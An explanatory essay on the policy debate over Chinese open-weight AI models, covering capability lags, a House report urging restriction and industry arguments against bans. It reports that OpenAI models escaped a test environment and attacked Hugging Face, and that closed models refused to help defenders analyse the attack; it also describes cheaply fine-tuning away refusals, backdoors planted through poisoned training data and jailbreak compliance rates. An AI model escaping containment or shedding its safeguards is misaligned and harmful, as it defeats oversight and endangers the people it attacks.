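# Open-weight AI models and China: the policy debate over release, access and governance

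## What open-weight models are, and how Chinese developers came to lead in them

An open-weight AI model is one that its developer has published as a file anyone may download. Most of the best-known AI systems, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, are closed, meaning the developer keeps the file and sells access to the model. Since early 2025, Chinese companies have published most of the strongest open-weight models, which people use worldwide, including many in the United States. Governments disagree about how to respond. Some officials and researchers want to restrict the Chinese models, others want to keep them available, and others want to test every powerful model, wherever it comes from.

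### What is in the file

The language model behind a chatbot consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The developer sets the weights through training, in which a computer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the model predicts text well. Later rounds of training shape how it answers questions. When someone types a prompt, the program turns the words into numbers, passes them through the weights and produces a reply piece by piece. Anyone with a copy of the weights therefore has the model. Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to WAM's *China's Moonshot releases breakthrough AI model for free download* (2026). The file takes up about 1.56 terabytes.

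A customer of a closed service sends text to the company's servers and gets text back, but never receives the weights. The company can log the exchange, refuse the request, raise the price, retire the model or close the account. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on a machine with no internet connection, so that medical records, for example, never leave the hospital. They can also alter the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. The result is a new model, called a derivative, which they can also publish.

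Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can keep the file for good. Existing copies will go on working even if the developer takes down the download page, goes bankrupt or comes under a new law. A government can try to stop new downloads, but it can't recall copies people already have. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond DeepSeek* that no central source shows how far open models have spread, because people can run them on any adequate hardware.

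### Open-weight, open-source, and whose server it is

Newspapers and politicians often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks AI developers to publish their training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a similar system. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included this information about the data. Fuller releases do exist, such as one from a public consortium in Switzerland that includes the weights, data and training code. But outsiders can typically run and change an open-weight model without being able to check what went into it or rebuild it from scratch.

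The licence may fall short of open source too. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone run, copy, modify, fine-tune and sell the model. But a business that offers customers direct access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use once it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Very large products must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions.

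A second confusion, about where the model runs, matters more for policy. Someone who uses Kimi K3 through Moonshot's own service is sending text to Moonshot, even though the weights are public. But other companies can host the same weights, and NVIDIA (2026), the American chip maker, offers K3 on its own platform. This is still hosted use, whereas self-hosting means running the weights on machines one controls. In the argument after K3, Semafor quoted the China technology expert Samm Sacks, who holds that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server rather than on who made the model. That seems right for worries about data flowing to China, but it doesn't address worries about what the weights themselves might do, since they are the same on any server.

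Self-hosting also takes hardware. Tom's Hardware, in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026), reported that K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips, and several machines of that kind to serve many users. Most people who use an open model of this size are therefore customers of a hosting service. A company that runs its own copy takes on work that a closed provider would do, such as security and software updates.

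### Safeguards that travel and safeguards that stay behind

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a program that steals passwords. On a closed service, the model may decline because its developer trained it to. This is a model-level safeguard, and it is part of the weights. A separate filter on the company's servers may also block the request, and staff may close the account if the requests continue. These are system-level safeguards.

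If the same person downloads an open-weight model, they get the trained refusal but not the filter or the staff. They can then fine-tune the model on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. A company that hosts an open-weight model can add its own filters, so the important distinction is between a model that runs under someone else's controls and a copy whose holder has no outside oversight.

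Safeguards can also block defenders, because they can't always distinguish them from attackers. When Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, was under cyberattack, it asked closed models for help, but their guardrails blocked the requests. Its staff turned to GLM, an open-weight Chinese model, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), which describes research by the analyst firm RedMonk.

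### From R1 to Kimi K3

Chinese developers started out behind. In October 2022 the US government cut off exports to China of the most powerful chips for training language models, and a month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Many Chinese laboratories began to catch up by using Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, which was still the most prominent open family at the end of 2024.

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou startup that grew out of a hedge fund, changed this. On January 20, 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI had announced the first such model, o1, only four months earlier. DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT License, a very permissive licence, and within days Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of market value in US stock market history. R1 was not the best model for every purpose, but according to Meinhardt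 and colleagues it appealed because it was free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough. It was cheap to run partly because of a design called mixture of experts, in which the model uses only a fraction of its weights at each step (37 billion out of 671 billion in R1's case). The design suited developers who were short of chips.

Other Chinese companies followed quickly. Baidu, the search company, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, although its chief executive had been among China's loudest advocates of closed models. Qwen, the model family from the e-commerce and cloud computing group Alibaba, spread most widely. Qwen3, released in April 2025, came in eight sizes, the largest with about 400 times as many weights as the smallest, so a developer could find one for almost any machine. By September 2025, Qwen had passed Llama as the most downloaded family on Hugging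 Face.

As of December 4, 2025, five Chinese laboratories had 22 releases ranked above the top American open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Developers can game such rankings, so the exact order means little, but gaming alone can't easily explain a gap this large. *The best Chinese open-weight models* (Understanding AI, 2025) likewise found that none of the open models released that year by Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others matched the top Chinese ones. In April 2026 Meta, which had led the field, kept its Muse Spark model closed. China leads partly because American companies have chosen not to release their best models openly.

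The pace picked up in 2026. In a single week in April, Moonshot, DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi released the three leading open-weight models at the time. Artificial Analysis, in *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), scored them at 52 to 54 on its index of general ability, against 60 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In June, Z.ai, a company formerly called Zhipu that began at Tsinghua University in Beijing, released GLM-5.2. Axios, in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), reported that it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at agentic work, where a model uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. This slightly overstated GLM-5.2's performance. Tom's Hardware reported that on one test of such work, which ran every model through the same software, GLM-5.2 scored about four points below Opus 4.8, at less than a fifth of the cost per test.

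Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published the weights on July 27. It was the largest open-weight model yet, and shares in AI companies fell on the announcement. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* (2026) that it would bring open models closer to the frontier than at any time since DeepSeek's R1. He attributed R1 to DeepSeek's speed in taking up a new idea, and K3 to Moonshot's skill in applying known approaches to data, algorithms, architecture and tools at scale. If Lambert is right, K3 is the more significant of the two, because steady execution is easier to repeat than a fast pivot. However, The Decoder noted in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) that K3 trailed the frontier badly in mathematics and cyber ability.

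Chinese models have never all been fully open, and their licence terms have changed over time. In 2024 Alibaba limited some Qwen models to research use. In 2025 Alibaba and DeepSeek moved to very permissive licences, though Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max. Terms tightened again in 2026, when Alibaba restricted commercial use of the largest version of Qwen 3.8-Max but not of a much smaller one.

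### How far behind, and how anyone can tell

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The lag is the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched or beat the open-weight model's score on a composite of many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to K3, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before December 3. The leader by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model.

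Raschka also worked out the lag of several models on the day their weights came out:

| Model | Developer | Weights published | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon (US) | December 2026 | 175 days |

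R1, which caused the greatest shock, was further behind by this count than Llama 3.1 had been six months before it.

The research group Epoch AI calculates the gap differently. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was "not significantly better". *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* (2026) reports that the average lag was four months. Epoch had found a lag of about three months in October 2025. By these estimates, open models have been keeping pace with the frontier without catching up. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (2026), Qian similarly complains that people in Washington describe China as "catching up" year after year, while evaluations keep placing its models months behind.

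The estimate of three or four months may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers may be tuning their models to the tests they can see, though the pattern alone doesn't prove it. The lag also varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives six to seven months for cyber ability. It is larger still for models small enough to run on a single server. All of these figures exclude models that closed laboratories have built but not released.

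A lag of a few months was still small enough to alarm people in Washington. In late July 2026 White House officials stepped up accusations that Chinese firms had copied American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. They hinted at sanctions and at a ban on American companies using Chinese models. The Chinese government vowed to retaliate. By September, according to Mozilla's chief technology officer, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it, but the threat of sanctions remained. Meinhardt and colleagues had also warned, months before K3, that the Chinese government might quickly constrain open release if it came to see a threat to national security. Both governments now had to decide whether anyone, in any country, should be able to download and keep a model this close to the frontier.

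## The case for restricting Chinese open-weight models

The fullest official argument for restriction is *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report that the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published on November 20, 2026. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had spent seven months examining why American companies build on Chinese models. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings and consulted AI developers, federal agencies and researchers.

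### Five findings, one argument

The report's five findings form a single argument, which begins with how widely Americans already use the models. Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading website for open models, according to the report as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The chairmen add that much of the use is hard to track.

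The second finding explains why the Chinese models have spread. They are cheap, easy to adapt and close to the frontier. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the committees consulted, behind six Chinese ones. A company that considers only its own costs therefore has little reason to stop using the Chinese models.

Third, the chairmen say that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distilling American models, and that American firms sell them training data. On this view, the competition is unfair. That may justify punishing the developers, but copying an ability doesn't make it more dangerous to the people who use it.

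The fourth finding is that open release is a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on China. The chairmen cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who wrote of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They believe the Chinese side has begun to take advantage of this dependence, since new licences make some large commercial users negotiate separate agreements. The press release (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026) has a blunter headline about China trying to get American companies "addicted".

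Finally, the chairmen argue that the risks grow as the models improve, and that ordinary tests may miss how Chinese models differ from others. They want the government to act before removing the models becomes slow and expensive, as happened with Huawei's network equipment. They write that in that case and similar ones, the warning came early but the response came far too late.

As Yeni Şafak noted, the investigation did not establish that the three companies' use of Chinese models had caused a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive information. The report also has a classified annex, which outsiders can't assess. The chairmen could fairly reply that it would be a mistake to wait for proof of harm. But the case for restriction then depends on whether its premises are true, and some are stronger than others.

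### The premises

Almost everyone accepts that nobody can recall a model once its weights are released. Even the industry letter against restrictions published by Microsoft (2026) concedes that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Removing a model's safeguards can also be cheap. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report gives a cost of about $4,400 for cutting the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open-weight model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. American officials had identified that model as the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks. All this makes misjudging a release more serious, but the same would be true of an American open-weight model.

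The next premise is specific to China. In *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, an essay for the website War on the Rocks, former State Department adviser Fedasiuk (2026) cites China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, under which companies "must support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work". The essay gives the example of a startup that builds a coding assistant on DeepSeek's own service. Every request sends pieces of the startup's code to servers in China, and a single request to DeepSeek's V3 model can hold up to 100,000 words.

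That is a good argument against using Chinese companies' servers, and it was central to the Select Committee's earlier report on DeepSeek, from 2025. HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report* recounts the committee's finding that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure linked to a Chinese military company. But Fedasiuk acknowledges that most users of Chinese open-weight models run them on their own computers, so this worry doesn't apply to them.

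The law could still matter to those users, because the government might order a developer to plant something in a model before release, or to withhold the next version. Beijing already appears able to shape what developers release. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models after the Chinese government proposed to ban exports of such technology. This supports the chairmen's claim that the developers "answer to Beijing", although here the pressure probably made the models less dangerous to Americans.

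Supporters of restrictions also worry that tests may miss a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a model's input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Fedasiuk cites research by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests models. The researchers found that as few as 250 doctored documents in the training data could create a backdoor in a model with 13 billion weights. A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it, so a compromised model could pass the usual safety tests. Tom Cotton (2026), who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned the Commerce Secretary in a July letter that Chinese models may contain backdoors and that auditing "produces limited assurances".

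The experiment shows that someone could plant a backdoor, but it doesn't show that a Chinese developer has done so. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, a column for Lawfare, calls this part of the House report "handwavy", since any AI system, Chinese or not, may have risks that are hard to detect. Supporters of restriction can reasonably reply that some developers are more likely than others to have planted a backdoor, even if one may be equally hard to find in any model. When tests can't settle the question, buyers have to rely on how far they trust the developer, and it is reasonable for them to consider the developer's government.

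The last premise is that state-backed low prices drive out rivals. The chairmen say that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, sees a familiar pattern, and told Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that China was using "state policy and capital" to kill competition. By the report's figures, which Uren repeats, American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones for the same amount of text.

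Subsidies probably explain only part of that gap. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* points out that any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, and competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. An American host can sell access to Qwen cheaply without help from Beijing because it doesn't have to recover the cost of training, which Alibaba has already paid. State money could still hurt American developers by helping Chinese ones give away models that are expensive to train, which is a narrower claim than the chairmen's but easier to defend.

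### Why the country of origin matters

Those who want to restrict Chinese models in particular need to explain why origin matters. If an American company released a model with the same abilities as Kimi K3, criminals could download it and strip out its safeguards in the same way, so someone worried only about capability would object to both releases equally.

Supporters of restrictions worry partly about sabotage ordered by the Chinese government, but many would object even if they were sure the models had no backdoors. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, distinguishes the Chinese state's direct use of AI systems from the dependence that follows when those systems spread. It argues that this dependence gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage and carries the Party's ideology, along with security flaws, into other countries' systems, "even when no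 one in Beijing lifts a finger".

Rogin and Frankel write in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that if much of the world builds on Chinese models, Beijing could influence technical standards, safety rules and even the political assumptions in software that hospitals, banks and armies use for decades. The House chairmen make a similar point about individual companies, saying that a company that adopts a model also takes in "the influence of those who developed and trained" it.

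*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that users can become dependent on Chinese models even though they can keep the files forever, because the leverage comes from the next release. A company that runs K3 today will soon want a better model. If its tools and staff are by then used to one family of Chinese models, the developer, or the government behind it, has some power over the company. Sharma criticises both those who want to ban the models and those who simply celebrate them, and she thinks this dependence is still shallow, since a ministry that can switch to an American model next quarter isn't tied to anyone.

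Supporters of restrictions often add that Chinese models have weaker safeguards. Fedasiuk cites a test of DeepSeek's R1 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of UK AISI. R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests that used common tricks for getting past refusals, against 8% for comparable American models. This gap reflects how particular developers trained particular models. A Chinese developer could strengthen its safeguards, and an American developer could release a model with equally weak ones. The result is therefore a better argument for safety standards than for restrictions based on nationality.

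### Attackers ignore bans

The main objection to a ban is that only law-abiding users would comply. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who expects a ban to stop legitimate American companies and researchers while "bad actors abroad would simply download" the files. Fedasiuk, despite listing many threats, agrees that a ban wouldn't work. He calls an outright ban "unenforceable in practice" because dozens of websites carry copies of DeepSeek and Qwen. A ban might also cover thousands of derivatives made by developers with no connection to China's security services.

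A rule about which models American companies may use would not have stopped one attack that the chairmen cite as an early warning. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A similar rule for Korean banks would not have stopped the attacker either.

Supporters can reply that most of the restrictions they propose are aimed at organizations that use the models, not at attackers. A rule meant to stop a bank from installing a model with a backdoor, or an agency from coming to depend on a Chinese supplier, would apply to the bank or the agency, and the law can reach both. Companies may even respond to pressure when no law requires them to. Cursor told the committees it was considering a move away from Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to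 Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*. The administration has also considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, in the hope of discouraging it without a ban.

MacCarthy argues that a ban would hinder some attackers too. They need somewhere to download the weights and somewhere to run them, and Hugging Face and the big American cloud companies are subject to American law. He compares such a ban to laws against child pornography, which governments outlaw even though criminals still find it. He opposes bans based on a model's origin and would outlaw only models that fail a safety test, but his point about enforcement applies to either kind of ban.

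I think he is partly right, at least about the largest models. Few criminals own the data-centre chips that K3 needs. But many can run a smaller model at home, and government hackers have their own machines. MacCarthy also concedes that American law can't easily reach hosts and users abroad. A ban would therefore make casual misuse harder but do little to stop capable attackers.

Restrictions could also aim to reduce the developers' revenue. Moonshot's income from its paid service has reportedly tripled since K3's release, according to Sharma, so there is some revenue to cut. But Bot Mutiny reports that Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer, so stopping them from using Chinese models would not directly reduce the developers' revenue. Customers in other countries could also keep paying.

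The reply works fairly well if the aim is to prevent dependence or keep backdoors out of important systems, but badly if the aim is to prevent cyberattacks or bioweapons. The House chairmen cite both kinds of danger to argue for restriction, but the proposed limits on use mainly address dependence and backdoors.

### A general ban, or limits for government

Few advocates of restrictions would ban everyone from downloading Chinese models, though Senator Josh Hawley made an early proposal in that direction. In July 2026 the Atlantic Council, a think tank that opposes such a ban, wrote that policymakers were considering measures that could have the same effect.

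The measures under discussion were less direct. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes plans to put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. Officials had also drafted an order that would make American companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models they host. Neither measure would stop people from downloading the models, but the threat of liability might persuade the big hosts to drop them, and most companies would then lose easy access.

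Sharma also doubts that a true ban on downloads would be lawful, and notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. Even a bill that would give the Commerce Department broad powers over foreign technology exempts open-source software meant for public use. The Senate Banking Committee's summary of the bill, *The ICTS Supply Chain Security Act* (2026), lists this exemption under free speech.

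The House chairmen, who are among the more cautious, would bar Chinese models only from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Cotton wants to ban agencies and contractors from using them, partly to create demand for American alternatives. He is particularly worried that defence companies use Cursor to write software for the Pentagon. Fedasiuk would instead set minimum safety scores for any model that American cloud companies distribute. He expects this to exclude many Chinese models without naming them.

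Some people accused of wanting to ban open-weight models don't support a ban. *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied critics' claims that the company wanted one. He supports mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

Limits on government use are much easier to justify than a general ban. A government already chooses its suppliers, and it can reasonably refuse a model for a power grid or a weapons system without first proving that the model is unsafe. But even these limits are hard to enforce, because an agency has to know which models are inside the products it buys, and its contractors might not know either. Cursor's main model was built on a Moonshot model, which the public learned only when an independent developer worked it out.

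## The case for keeping Chinese open-weight models available

Opponents of restrictions think Cursor's use of a Moonshot model, which the House chairmen saw as a warning, was an ordinary business decision. They see a company that found a capable model it could adapt cheaply and built a product on it. They think American companies should stay free to do this, and that a ban would harm the United States more than it would protect it.

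### The industry letter of July 2026

Their best-known statement is an open letter dated July 24, 2026, three days before Moonshot published K3's weights. Nvidia's original version, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. Google, OpenAI and Amazon joined later, but Anthropic did not. DoorDash, one of the companies the House committees examined, also signed. By August 3, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories.

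The signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", widen access to computing power and invest in shared datasets and tests. They never mention China, as CNAS noted in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026). This leaves a gap in the argument, because the benefits of open-weight models justify keeping Chinese ones only if the others aren't good enough. The best American open-weight model trails the best Chinese one by roughly three months, so a ban would set American users of open models back by about that much. They would also have to redo anything they had built on Chinese models.

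Many of the signatories would profit from more open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who promoted the letter, acknowledged this in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026): "Free AI should be great for chips." Nvidia sells the hardware that companies need to run their own models. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) argues that everyone weighing in had a business reason to oppose a ban. Replit, for instance, sells services built on other companies' models and wants those models to be cheap.

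OpenAI is harder to explain this way, since it mostly sells access to closed models. Forlini suggests it may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. In June the Trump administration had effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition". These possible motives don't refute anyone's argument, but they make a long list of signatures weak evidence for it.

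### Control over the model

Huang told Axios that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese models. He called it a "misconception" that a downloaded model gives Beijing access, because a company can customise the model and run it in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what the model can reach. Self-hosting does keep data away from China, as Samm Sacks's point about servers implies. A sandbox helps less when the model's output leaves it, such as when a company puts code the model wrote into its products.

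Control has everyday advantages too, such as keeping confidential records in-house. According to American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*, the telecoms company AT&T already uses open models, some of them Chinese, for about a quarter of its AI work and expects that share to reach 80%.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a model on a local device avoids network delays and outages. A search-and-rescue drone, for example, can't always wait for an answer from a distant data centre. This is a good reason to want small open models, but it has little to do with K3, which needs a data-centre machine of its own.

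### Research

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) is still the fullest account of what researchers gain from open weights. Researchers need the weights to study what happens inside a model. They also need a copy that won't disappear, because nobody can repeat an experiment on a closed model that its developer has retired. Some experiments also require a model without safety filters. One team used language models to simulate online behavior, including abuse that most closed models would refuse to generate.

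Researchers can't answer every question about a model from its weights alone. They need to see the training data to find out whether the model picked up a bias from it, and even to trust a test score, since the data may have included the test questions. Few Chinese or American developers release their training data.

The letter's signatories go further and say that openness may make AI safer, as it did for software, because more people can look for flaws. The comparison is only partly right, because programmers can read source code and see what it does, whereas weights are billions of numbers that even specialists struggle to interpret. Maintainers of open-source software can also fix a flaw and send users an update, while a flaw in released weights stays in every copy until its holder chooses to replace it. Still, open models have a real advantage over closed ones in that outsiders can test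 them as hard as they like without asking the developer.

### Defenders, and whether closed models would do

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face has become the main example of the defensive value of open models. The attackers were OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test environment. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff wanted AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, full of real attack commands. Closed models refused to help, but the open model GLM-5.2, running on the company's own machines, did in hours what would usually have taken days. This also kept the stolen passwords and keys in the log on those machines.

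Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors, but concludes that a ban would have stopped an American company from defending its network.

Closed developers have begun to let trusted defenders past the filters. Anthropic's Glasswing project and OpenAI's Daybreak give leading security firms and researchers access to advanced cyber models (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). If such schemes covered everyone who needed them, defenders would have much less use for open weights.

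Supporters of open models can reasonably reply that a small company attacked on a Saturday night probably isn't on anyone's list of trusted defenders, and that even if it is, it has to send its most sensitive logs to a supplier. Access can also be withdrawn. The Next Web reports that when the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's two models in June, the company found it impractical to enforce a nationality rule on a shared cloud service, so it switched both off worldwide. Any defender relying on them would have lost access through no fault of its own.

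These replies justify having a strong model on one's own machines, but it need not be a Chinese one. Under a ban, Hugging Face could still have tried an American open-weight model, though Sherman assumes it would have been left with the closed models that had refused. Hugging Face doesn't report trying an American one, and a weaker model might or might not have managed the job. Hugging Face itself draws the modest lesson that defenders should choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It adds that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted services.

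Attackers can download the same models. In a statement Anthropic published on July 27, Dario Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, help competition and give customers control. But he thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more than defenders. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. The defensive argument for open weights is therefore much stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, because a defender with a good model can find and patch a security hole in days.

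### Prices and power

Competition among hosts keeps open models cheap. American Action Forum cites a study that found closed models cost six times as much on average and estimated the possible savings from switching at $24.8 billion for 2025. That figure covers open models from every country, so it overstates what a ban on Chinese ones would cost. Startups would be hurt most. In a separate letter of July 22, the startup accelerator Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies wrote that losing foreign models would be a "tax on intelligence", according to JP Schnapper-Casteras, a partner at a venture capital firm, writing for the Atlantic Council. They cited a survey of founders in which nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products.

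Dean Ball of OpenAI has raised the worry that companies may stop paying to develop better models if customers can get nearly the same thing free. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that free models are little threat if customers keep paying for the best ones, and that if customers stop, they have decided the best isn't worth the price. Linux, the free operating system, moved the software industry's profits elsewhere, for instance into cloud computing, without destroying the industry. The argument about customers has a gap, though, because a customer might value the best models highly and still be willing to wait three months for a free version. The developer would then have three months to earn back the cost of training.

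One argument for open-weight models is that, without them, a few closed developers would decide what AI will and won't do for everyone. Kapoor and colleagues point out that anyone who holds the weights can set different rules. They also warn of monoculture, where so many products depend on one model that a single flaw affects all of them, as happened when researchers found security holes in widely used computer processors. Huang likewise warns of a "single point of attack".

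But open models can produce a monoculture too. Alibaba's Qwen family has more than 200,000 derivatives, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, and these may share the original models' flaws. Kapoor and colleagues add that open weights are unlikely to make the market for AI chips less concentrated.

### What a ban might set off

Brookings expects a ban to invite retaliation, which Beijing has already threatened in response to sanctions, and to weaken American companies' incentive to innovate. It compares a ban to the punitive tariffs that have kept Chinese electric cars out of the United States. American buyers got higher prices and less choice, and Chinese carmakers took over markets elsewhere. Supporters of restrictions could answer that protection sometimes gives an industry time to grow, and that Senator Cotton wants federal agencies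 to buy American models for this reason.

A related warning, from an essay in Just Security, is that restrictions would lead the rest of the world to adopt Chinese models, because most governments, universities and startups can't afford to train a frontier model and will build on whichever open ones are available. This is a persuasive case against restricting American open releases, which are the essay's subject. But a ban on using Chinese models inside the United States would affect the supply of American models in Kenya or Brazil only indirectly, if American developers fell behind because they could no longer study and build on the best open work. The Hudson Institute also opposes a ban, but wants the United States and its allies to build their own open models at scale.

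### Measuring the added harm

These benefits have to be weighed against the harm that open release does. Most people on this side of the debate think only marginal risk should count, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. For example, withholding a model doesn't protect anyone from instructions that are already on Wikipedia.

Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea into a six-step method and tried it on two kinds of misuse. Their results date from February 2024.

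| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat: who would do what, with what resources? | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for holes to exploit | Individuals or online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one hole | Photoshop and face-swapping tools exist; users of one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
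| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, defenders' own scans, rewards for reporting bugs | Platforms remove known images, but the tools run on home devices |
| 4. Added risk from open models | The researchers knew of no successful use by criminals | Users can fine-tune a model to depict a particular person, and many have |
| 5. Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the same models, and know their own systems better | Nobody can recall the models; platforms can act against specially tailored ones |
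| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep access to the best tools and use them | Small and anonymous platforms may go on spreading the images |

The researchers judged the added risk low for software flaws and considerable for sexual images, so the method doesn't always support release. It also shows where two people disagree. Someone who thinks open models make hacking much more dangerous may doubt the assumption in the last row, that defenders will stay ahead.

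The result depends heavily on whether the fourth step compares the open model with a web search or with a closed model behind filters. In the second case, the analyst has to find out how well the filters work, because a closed model with poor filters may be nearly as easy to misuse as an open one.

The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. That didn't make them wrong, but none of the six could show on its own whether open models had increased the danger. The method also doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its harms, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

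The entry on criminal use of open models is the most outdated, because an attacker has since reportedly used a DeepSeek model to break into South Korean banks. Yet researchers have been slow to repeat the comparison using newer models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) finds that most evaluations still don't measure a model systematically against existing tools. It also warns that a comparison on release day isn't conclusive, because users may later fine-tune the model to be more dangerous.

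### Monitoring instead of restriction

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised President Biden on open-weight models after receiving 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor specific dangers, set thresholds for action and track how long open models took to match closed ones. The government could then restrict access if the dangers grew.

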